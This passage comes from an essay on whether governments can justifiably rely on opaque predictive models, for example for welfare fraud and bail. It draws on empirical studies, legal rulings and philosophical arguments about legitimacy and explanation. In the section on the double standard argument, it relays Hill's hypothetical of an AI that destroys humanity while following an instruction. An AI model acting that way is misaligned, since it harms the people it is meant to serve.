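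*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) raises a related objection to comparisons between doctors and machines. A system may be more reliable than doctors across a population but less reliable for one local community, or for patients with a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. A claimant who asks how reliable the model is for people like her faces the same problem, because she is like other people in many ways.

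Durán also denies that good test results are enough. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. This means that if someone picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the higher score to the one from the convicted or wanted group about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes the score, loosely, to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two groups of photographs.

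Durán argues that this gave nobody a reason to believe that a particular person was a criminal. What counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no knowledge of either. Other critics noticed that in the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals wore white-collared shirts and the criminals didn't. Testing on more photographs from the same collection can't reveal this kind of error, because those photographs have the same flaw.

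Durán therefore adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether the program draws on established knowledge of its subject, and whether its results survive debate and testing by other people. The first resembles Hong's requirement of a plausible mechanism. These additions make the theory more convincing but less useful to an agency that has only a good test score. Durán admits that he hasn't settled how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict.

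*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) gives another reason to care about what a model responds to. Some models that detected Covid in medical images were sensitive to the amount of space above the patient's shoulder. Their diagnoses might go wrong without warning if a hospital started positioning its patients differently, though a strict reliabilist might not mind the sensitivity as long as the diagnoses were right.

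Even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors could all accept its prediction, yet some would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In their *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

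An accurate model also does no good if people ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that this preference is reason enough for designers to take interpretability seriously. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software. However, explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, so an agency would have to measure their effect on its own staff.

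### Opaque models that predicted well

The best-known evidence that an opaque model could improve official decisions comes from bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this by combining many decision trees, then tested it on cases they had left out of the training data.

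The judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, jailing the same number of people but choosing those with the highest predicted risk cut failures to appear by about 25 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42 per cent fewer people with the same failure rate.

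For their simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have acted like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the records don't contain. Another of their comparisons avoids this assumption by using the fact that defendants came before lenient or strict judges more or less by chance. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of defendants and had 18.7 per cent fewer failures to appear. The researchers then took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and calculated that jailing the same extra number, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut failures to appear by 32.9 per cent.

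The model's advantage seems to come partly from consistency. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it outperformed the judges. When judges departed from their usual pattern, they were apparently responding more often to noise than to useful private information.

These figures describe New York's bail system before 2020, when the state ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. A later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), studies judges who receive an algorithm's advice. It reports that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent improved on the algorithm. An agency that could identify those judges might learn what they notice that the algorithm doesn't take into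 account.

The field experiment in child protection, in which hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent, is better evidence than any simulation. It compared outcomes for children whose social workers had the risk score and children whose social workers didn't, so nobody had to guess what a different decision would have led to. It also measured the harm the agency wanted to prevent. But it tested the score together with the social workers who used it, so its result doesn't apply to software that acts alone.

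AI forecasters have improved quickly on questions about public events, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time.

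The result applies to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, so a buyer who picked an ordinary bot couldn't expect forecasts as good as an expert's. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But some of the questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters could see the market price, which is a good estimate. *The copier line*, an analysis of those scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Matching an expert on these questions is therefore less impressive, because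 copying the market price would do about as well.

This progress refutes the general claim that nobody can have good grounds for trusting an opaque prediction, because anyone can check the bots' scores even though nobody can fully explain the language models they rely on. It is much weaker evidence about fraud models. Forecasting questions get a public answer whatever the bots predict, and the bots can use news coverage of them, but there is no news coverage of whether a particular claimant hid her wages.

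### Opaque models that predicted badly

Predicting individual lives has proved much harder. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and a large group of colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen, using

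R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well.

Newer methods might do somewhat better than those used in the challenge, which took place in 2017. In 2023 a team in Denmark trained a model similar to a language model on national records and beat earlier methods at predicting which adults would die within four years. But in 2024 some of the challenge's organisers reported interviews with 40 of the American families, and concluded that such outcomes will often be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets. One reason is that even a model that finds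 patterns older ones missed can't use information absent from its data, such as important events that happen after the data are collected.

Secret commercial models haven't always beaten amateurs either. COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it for more than a million people. *Psychological AI*, an article on building psychological principles into algorithms, notes that COMPAS was no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. In the 2018 study that found this, by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, COMPAS correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 65 per cent of the time, and groups of online workers did so 67 per cent of the time. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that people did worse than algorithms when they didn't learn the answer after each guess,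 as judges usually don't. COMPAS may therefore beat a real judge, but it was not clearly more accurate than a model that anyone could have inspected, which used only age and number of past convictions.

Predictive policing software did badly in Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for the city's police in 2018. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a place and a shift. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a per cent. The predictions were for places that officers hadn't patrolled, so patrols can't have prevented the predicted crimes.

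A low success rate doesn't prove that the software was worse than chance, because random guesses would rarely have been right either. Geolitica's predictions covered squares about 500 feet wide, and roughly 670 of them would fit in Plainfield. If one crime of the right type happened somewhere in the city during a shift, a randomly chosen square would be correct 0.15 per cent of the time. The software could have been nearly three times as accurate as that and still sent officers to the wrong place about 199 times out of 200. The superstition comparison also doesn't fit Plainfield's police, because they stopped paying for the software, and a captain told The Markup that they had hardly used it. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

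Rotterdam relied on its model more heavily than Plainfield did. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' personal impressions. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023, after the city had stopped using it. Outside experts who saw the results thought it did little better than guessing. Rotterdam therefore fits the critics' description better than Plainfield does, though it is not clear how much Rotterdam's officials believed in the ranking.

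In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), the computer scientist Angelina Wang and three colleagues argue that we should expect such failures. They examine software that predicts a person's future and uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight important systems and found that the same objections applied to all eight. For example, the data don't match the people the system will be used on, the measured outcome isn't what the agency cares about, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They conclude that redesign won't easily fix these problems.

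Eight systems chosen for their importance can't show that every such system fails. The child-protection experiment also counts against the argument, since children had fewer injuries despite all the listed problems. The argument applies only partly to some fraud models, because they look for existing fraud, such as a forged payslip, instead of predicting a future event, such as a missed court date. An agency can often check a suspicion of existing fraud before acting on it, for example by calling the employer, which makes errors less harmful if the agency actually checks.

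### How a bad model can pass a test

Records of past decisions leave out some outcomes. Suppose the imaginary agency investigates only flagged claims and finds 1,200 frauds among them. Because it hasn't looked for fraud in the other claims, it calculates that the model catches every fraudster, when the model actually catches 60 per cent.

A random control group like DWP's would correct the figure, but it has to be large. The agency would expect to find eight or nine frauds among 1,000 unflagged claims. By chance it might easily find as few as four or as many as fourteen, so its estimate of the number of missed frauds could range from under 400 to over 1,300.

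Courts can't choose at random whom to jail just to learn what those people would have done if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) instead uses differences in how often judges release defendants. Suppose that 20 per cent of released defendants fail to appear when a judge releases 70 per cent of all defendants, 22 per cent when a judge releases 80 per cent, and 24 per cent when a judge releases 90 per cent. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 26 per cent if judges released everybody. The method works only if cases reach judges roughly at random and the trend continues, but it is much better than ignoring the people in jail.

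A test can also measure the wrong thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula to raise debts, so a model trained on those debts could have learned to predict almost perfectly who would receive one. It would have passed any test against those records, even though many of the debts were false. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) sets out questions that developers should answer before they build anything, including whether the data can represent what the agency wants to know.

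Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a low risk. The prediction was statistically correct, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. Durán uses the case to show that an accurate model can still be unreliable for the purpose doctors have in mind. London replies that the model was right about these patients' risk of death under the care they normally received, and that the error would be using it to decide who needs care. Both agree that a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would probably kill some of them.

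A test report can also go out of date because conditions change, even if the model doesn't. Suppose a recession brings 100,000 new claimants to the imaginary agency, all of them honest. The model still catches 60 per cent of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, but it now flags 9,900 innocent people, and its precision falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, press this point against Durán and Jongsma. They imagine a model that has learned to predict severe cancer among people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may go on overestimating the danger, and patients may have surgery they don't need. Moving a system to a new place can cause similar trouble. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended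 cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors, and a hospital shouldn't assume the doctors were wrong.

Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the model on newer data, but tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Hatherley warns that the updated version may give a different answer for a patient whose details are identical to an earlier patient's, and that extra data sometimes make a model less accurate. Users also learn when to trust a particular version, so after an update the joint performance of people and software can drop sharply until users adjust.

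Finally, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Lazaro calls this a move from prediction to preemption, since institutions try to act before the predicted event happens. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 100 families has a 40 per cent chance of a child being injured, and help from social workers halves the risk. Twenty children are injured instead of 40. An evaluator who compares the predictions with the injuries will think that the model overestimated the risk. If developers retrain the model on these results, it will give similar families lower scores, and they may lose the help that reduced the risk.

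Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. If police patrol a district because software predicts drug offences there, they will record offences that they would have missed elsewhere, and the next version of the software will be trained on those records. Véliz and colleagues describe a medical case that is even harder to detect. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, the patient survives and the operation looks like a success. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

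### Checks that an agency can carry out

An opaque system has been properly tested if the agency can show that it did the following:

1. It tested the model on claims made after the training data ended, with fraud as common as it is among real claimants, and it reported precision as well as sensitivity.
2. It compared the model with random selection, with its own staff and with a short checklist. *Psychological AI* describes a bail model that keeps only a few facts and rounds their weights, which would make a good rival for a complicated one.
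3. It investigated a random sample of unflagged claims as thoroughly as flagged ones, without telling investigators which were which.
4. It checked the "correct" answers themselves, for example by having an independent team review some past fraud findings from the original documents.
5. It repeated the tests after every update and every major change in the law or the claimants, and decided in advance how bad the results would have to be for it to stop using the model.
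6. If a flag leads to something serious, such as a suspended payment, it ran a trial to find out what the whole procedure does to people, including those it wrongly flags.
7. It gave outside auditors enough data to repeat the calculations.

The agency can run all of these checks without explaining the model or publishing its weights, so secrecy and complexity aren't good reasons to skip them. They do cost money. If investigating a claim costs £50, the imaginary agency spends £305,000 on its 6,100 flagged claims and another £50,000 on a random sample of 1,000 others. An agency that considers this too expensive can still use the model, but it won't know how many frauds it misses, and it shouldn't tell claimants or ministers that it knows.

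## Whether an accurate prediction is enough without reasons

Even if a model passes every test, a claimant who loses her benefit may feel that "the software is usually right" is no reason for the decision. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, a paper on automated decision systems, argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. Legitimacy is about what entitles the people who control a system to make decisions with it. For example, a passer-by who correctly guesses that a woman is claiming benefits fraudulently has no right to stop her payments.

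### Three norms of administrative law

Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, identifies three norms in American administrative law, the body of law that controls what government agencies may do:

1. Agencies judge people individually, by criteria they have announced.
2. There is a rational link between what a regulation does and what it is for.
3. Courts and other outsiders can review decisions, and the public can see how agencies reach them.

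On the first norm, Bell cites a 1998 Supreme Court case. A company had refused to bargain with a union because it doubted that most of its workers still supported the union. The official standard required only a reasonable doubt, but in practice the labour board made employers prove that the union had lost its majority. The Court ruled that an agency can't announce one standard and apply another, even if it does so consistently. Bell thinks using a learned model is much the same. The legal standard may be whether a claimant is able to work, while the model applies whatever combination of facts went with successful claims in the past.

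Bell illustrates the second norm with long-distance truck drivers. Suppose a model finds that crashes correlate with a driver's credit score, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse, and an agency publishes a licensing rule based on this finding. Although nothing about the rule is secret, he expects that courts would strike it down unless the agency could explain the connection with dangerous driving. Many safe drivers would lose their livelihoods because of facts that seem irrelevant. Others would work on their credit scores instead of their driving. Members of the public who objected to the proposed rule would have to show that the correlation was a coincidence or find its cause themselves, which should have been the agency's job.

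By contrast, American law long accepted a cruder rule with an obvious rationale. From 1960, airlines could not use pilots aged 60 or over, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, and Bell notes that individual medical records would have given better results. Administrative law already allowed regulators to give up some accuracy for a rule that people could understand.

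Bell's claim about the truck drivers is a prediction, and car insurance suggests that people are less united than he implies. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2007 that scores based on credit history help predict insurance claims, although nobody had established why. Most states let insurers use these scores to set prices, while California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't. But a higher premium from one company is less serious than a government ban on doing one's job, so legislators could accept the first and reject the second.

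The norms also apply unevenly. According to Bell, American law generally doesn't treat being investigated as a harm, so an agency has much more freedom in choosing whom to investigate than in deciding a claim. A fraud score that only selects files for checking may not be subject to any of the three norms. Bell also distinguishes predictions from findings about the past. Models are good at predictions, such as whether a pilot will be safe. But he would prefer witnesses and documents to a correlation for deciding whether an employer punished someone for joining a union, because that depends on what happened at one workplace.

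### Danaher's argument from legitimacy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), makes a more general argument, which doesn't rely on any country's law. "Algocracy" is his term for government organised around computer algorithms, including systems in which people still make the final decisions. He sets aside worries about privacy and concentrates on whether people can understand the systems that govern them. In outline, he argues:

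1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the view that good results aren't enough to justify a procedure. If they were, Danaher argues, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. He also rejects the opposite view, that only the procedure matters, because a respectful procedure can lead to terrible decisions. He borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, who opposed giving power to the wisest citizens even if they would rule better. Estlund held that people subject to a procedure must be able to understand the reasons that justify it.

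An obvious objection is that taxes can be legitimate even though hardly anyone understands tax law in detail. Perhaps taxpayers need to know only that a program looks for likely tax evaders. Danaher answers that this isn't enough if the state is to respect citizens as moral equals. He thinks they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses, though they needn't understand every calculation. This middle position is reasonable, but he doesn't say how much understanding is enough, and we can't use the premise to decide particular cases without knowing that.

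Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A program puts each item on whichever shelf has space, so books may end up beside kitchen appliances, and workers need the program to find anything. They know the purpose of the arrangement but could not run the warehouse without the software. He expects public decisions to become similarly opaque because companies and governments keep systems secret, machine-learning models are hard to interpret, and programmers build new programs on top of old ones until no one understands the whole.

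Of the three sources of opacity, only the difficulty of interpretation is specific to learned models. A government could reduce the other two by changing its contracts and its secrecy laws. Danaher accepts that more understandable systems are possible in principle, but thinks the commercial and political obstacles are large. He also considers whether the real threat comes from the experts who design the systems. He replies that, if so, rule by experts has the same defect as rule by algorithm.

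Albania's government announced that, to remove corruption, an AI avatar would choose the winners of all public contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) reports a warning from Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota that citizens may welcome such systems too quickly when democratic institutions are failing. An Albanian firm that lost contracts to bribery may reasonably prefer an opaque program to a minister whose corrupt reasons it understood.

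Danaher would probably not call that preference foolish. He concedes that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and may reduce some human prejudice, so he doubts that societies should simply resist them. He concludes that a government has to weigh the loss of understanding against a system's benefits.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a stricter view and treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, whether it comes from secrecy or complexity. On this view, a public decision fails a basic democratic test if the authorities can't connect it to the facts and the rules in a way the affected person can follow.

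Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to a violation of the public's rights or of what rulers owe the public. Volkov adds that an algorithm doesn't seem to have such obligations in the way a human ruler does, so anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

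The first part of the reply is useful because it directs attention to specific wrongs, such as leaving a claimant unable to prepare an appeal because she doesn't know what counted against her. The second part matters less for current government software. An agency that buys a fraud model still has a duty to give reasons for its decisions, even though the model itself has no such duty.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023) that giving someone adequate reasons respects her as an agent, a person who can consider them and respond. Each unexplained decision therefore involves a moral loss, although a large gain in efficiency may outweigh it. They also worry about the combined effect of many such decisions. Max Weber described modern history as a process of disenchantment, in which people came to see the world as something they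 could understand. Bureaucracy was part of this process because it was supposed to replace magic and tradition with expertise and reasons. If agencies rely on inscrutable predictions, citizens may again live under powers they can't understand, even if the predictions are excellent.

This comes closer to the comparison with divination than anything in Bell or Danaher, and it doesn't accuse anyone of believing in a method that fails. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi exempt predictions that people can verify for themselves. A flag for a forged payslip would qualify if an official checked it. The official could then give the claimant an ordinary reason, that the employer had never heard of her. The exemption wouldn't cover a prediction that she will commit fraud next year, because the official would have nothing to check.

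### Human officials are opaque too

People may demand more of software than of each other. Judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision, as Young (2022) notes in a British Psychological Society article on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. The researchers think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

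There is good evidence that people don't always understand even their own decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. The shoppers gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and nobody mentioned position. Magistrates deciding on bail are supposed to weigh many facts about a defendant. But Mandeep Dhami's 2003 study of hearings in two London courts found that most of their decisions could be predicted by a simple rule, based on whether the prosecution, the police or an earlier court had already taken a strict position.

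The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues drew on such evidence in 2019 to argue against holding algorithms to a stricter standard of explanation than people. When a judge explains a sentence, people want reasons in everyday terms, such as what the judge believed about the crime and what the sentence was meant to achieve, rather than an account of the judge's brain cells. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's explanation should be of the same kind, for example which facts counted most and what would have changed the result. People who insist on inspecting a program's inner workings are asking for something no human official has ever provided, and they may rule out a system that makes better decisions.

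The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reach a similar conclusion about American law. They argued in 2017 and 2019 that an agency can usually meet its duties by explaining what an algorithm is for, how it was designed and how well it performed in tests. Courts already defer to agencies on technical questions and don't demand a complete account of how an official's mind worked. Bell disagrees about rules like the one for truck drivers, where he thinks a valid correlation wouldn't satisfy a court. He also doubts their view that using race or sex could be lawful if enough other variables were added.

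Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues with a case where everyday reasons don't help. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have told engineers what they needed to know, which was that the design relied on one sensor. Once they knew that, they could change the design, which nobody can do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that because people choose how to build software, they are more responsible for how it works than for how each other's brains work, and should hold it to a higher standard.

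Robodebt supports the view that people need to know how a system works to challenge its decisions. An everyday explanation of a false debt would have been that the system "thought" a student had hidden her earnings. To challenge the debt, she needed to know that the system had divided her annual pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.

They also point out that some models may not have reasons that can be put in everyday terms. An image-recognition network may combine the colours of hundreds of pixels into a quantity that matches no human concept. If that quantity decides the outcome, an explanation that refers to ears or fur will be at best a rough approximation.

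Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that software may be no more opaque than people but still objects to the double standard argument. Hill argues that human opacity is familiar because people's hidden mental processes share an evolutionary history and go wrong in known ways. AI systems have different designs, data and goals, and change quickly, so their hidden processes may go wrong in new ways. Hill's examples include an AI that destroys humanity while following an instruction and one that develops new forms of racism that nobody thinks to look for.

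Familiar errors can still be large. New York's judges differed so much in strictness that a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty. Hill's argument does show that experience with human prejudice is a poor guide to what a model will do. It supports testing each system before use, perhaps more strictly than a new employee would be tested, since one model may decide every case.

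Two management scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw had a similar dispute in 2026. Jemielniak argues in *The Optimization Trap* that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it makes their predictions more accurate. This happens partly because AI optimises a measurable substitute for the real goal. He cites an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Less money had been spent on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It predicted spending well, which made the mistake harder to notice.

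Jemielniak thinks opacity does harm when people also presume that a system is objective, and that opacity alone isn't the problem, since many institutions are opaque. People are much less likely to dispute a score of 73 out of 100 than a manager's "gut feeling" about a candidate, because the score looks like a measurement. A score can therefore deter a claimant from objecting even if the official using it doesn't believe in it.

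Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, answers that Jemielniak compares real software with imaginary people, since human organisations also ignore warnings and fail to question their goals. Her example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after years of treating signs of danger as normal. She also says that Jemielniak never identifies who holds the "widespread faith" in AI that he attacks. In her view, failures like the healthcare algorithm are reasons to choose better targets and audit the results. In some organisations, algorithms have made decisions easier to question by leaving a record that people can examine and compare.

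Przegalinska is right about the proper comparison, and neither scholar offers new data that would settle which arrangement does better. But her defence of algorithms depends on somebody being able to examine them. An examiner can run the same case through a model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, whereas no judge could honestly decide a case over and over in this way. Software is therefore potentially much easier to test than a person, if the agency lets an auditor or the claimant's lawyer run the tests.

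### What courts have required

American courts have mostly asked whether a person could challenge the result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed against a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted COMPAS, the secret commercial risk score. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information about him that went into the score and the judge had given other reasons. But the court also ruled that a score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must warn judges, for example, that the method is a trade secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals.

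Even if Loomis had checked the inputs, he would not have known whether the formula weighted them sensibly. The warnings also rely on judges to discount a score by the right amount, which they have no way of knowing.

Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's formula, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but neither they nor the district could recalculate a score, because the company kept the formula secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find a mistake. He said the company could keep its secrets, but a public body that couldn't use the formula fairly would have to stop using it. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

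The same judge rejected the teachers' other argument, that the scores were too unreliable to be rational, because the constitution lets governments use fairly blunt tools. The teachers made progress with their argument that they couldn't check the formula.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined work, benefits, tax, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods and didn't tell people when it flagged them. It also refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges couldn't tell how it worked or whether it discriminated. They held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Unlike American law as Bell describes it, the court considered a risk report serious in itself, even though an official still had to investigate.

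France's Constitutional Council came closest to banning a kind of model. In June 2018 it approved a law allowing fully automated administrative decisions, on the condition that the agency understands the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This limit doesn't clearly exclude a learned model that stays fixed after training, and it doesn't apply if an official makes the decision with the model's help.

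The EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

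None of these rulings requires a full explanation of what causes a model's correlations. The judges mainly wanted someone outside the agency to be able to find a mistake.

### Which European duties apply now

The GDPR's right to an explanation is already in force, but it covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily.

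Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill much of the remaining gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if an official took part. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported that month that the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter, and would still have begun on 2 August 2026 under the wording that the European Commission proposed for the amendment. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were among those postponed,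 so an agency could argue that the right does not yet apply to any system. A claimant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would be wise to rely on other laws as well.

| Duty | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | Serious decisions made solely by automated means | In force |
| AI Act ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Predictions about individuals that rest only on their traits or personality | In force since February 2025 |
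| AI Act, Article 86 | Serious decisions based on a high-risk system, even with a human involved | Arguably in force, but open to dispute |
| AI Act duties on testing, records and human oversight | High-risk systems, including those for benefits | Postponed to December 2027 |
| National duties to give reasons | Many administrative decisions, with or without software | In force, but they differ by country |

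The postponed chapter also contains the AI Act's duty to tell people when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. Even if Article 86 applies, a claimant may therefore not know that there was a system to ask about. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks agencies should avoid the problem by not using black boxes for serious decisions. In an influential article from 2019, she argues that for records with meaningful entries, such as age or number of convictions, a simple model can usually be found that predicts about as well as a complicated one. Her example is a set of rules that a computer learned from data about defendants in Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is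 true:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can apply them to himself and spot a wrong date of birth. He can also see that the first rule treats young men worse than young women, and ask a court whether that is lawful.

Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model always matched the black box, the agency could use it instead. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes the black box in the other 10 per cent of cases. An agency that flags 6,100 people could then send about 610 of them an explanation from a model that wouldn't have flagged them.

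But a readable model may still be a bad one. Caseworkers could read Amsterdam's Smart Check, and it was no better than they were at choosing whom to investigate. Bell's rule for truck drivers would also be easy to read, yet it would lack his rational link. Danaher adds that when computer scientists call a model interpretable, they often mean that a trained colleague could interpret it, which isn't enough for citizens. And where a complicated model does predict better, as may happen with medical images, following Rudin's advice means accepting less accurate predictions.

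### Explanations added afterwards

Most agencies that already own a black-box system will prefer to add explanations to it. A popular type is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have reversed the result. The Court of Justice had something similar in mind in the Austrian case.

In a small logistic model, for example, a claim with a total score of 2.0 has a fraud probability of 88 per cent, and the agency investigates any claim above 80 per cent. A recent change of bank account added 0.9 to the score. Without it, the score would be 1.1 and the probability 75 per cent, so the agency can truthfully write, "We would not have selected your claim if you had kept the same bank account." Claiming within a week of moving house added another 0.7. If only that factor were removed, the probability would be 79 per cent, so the agency could just as truthfully have given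 the house move as the reason.

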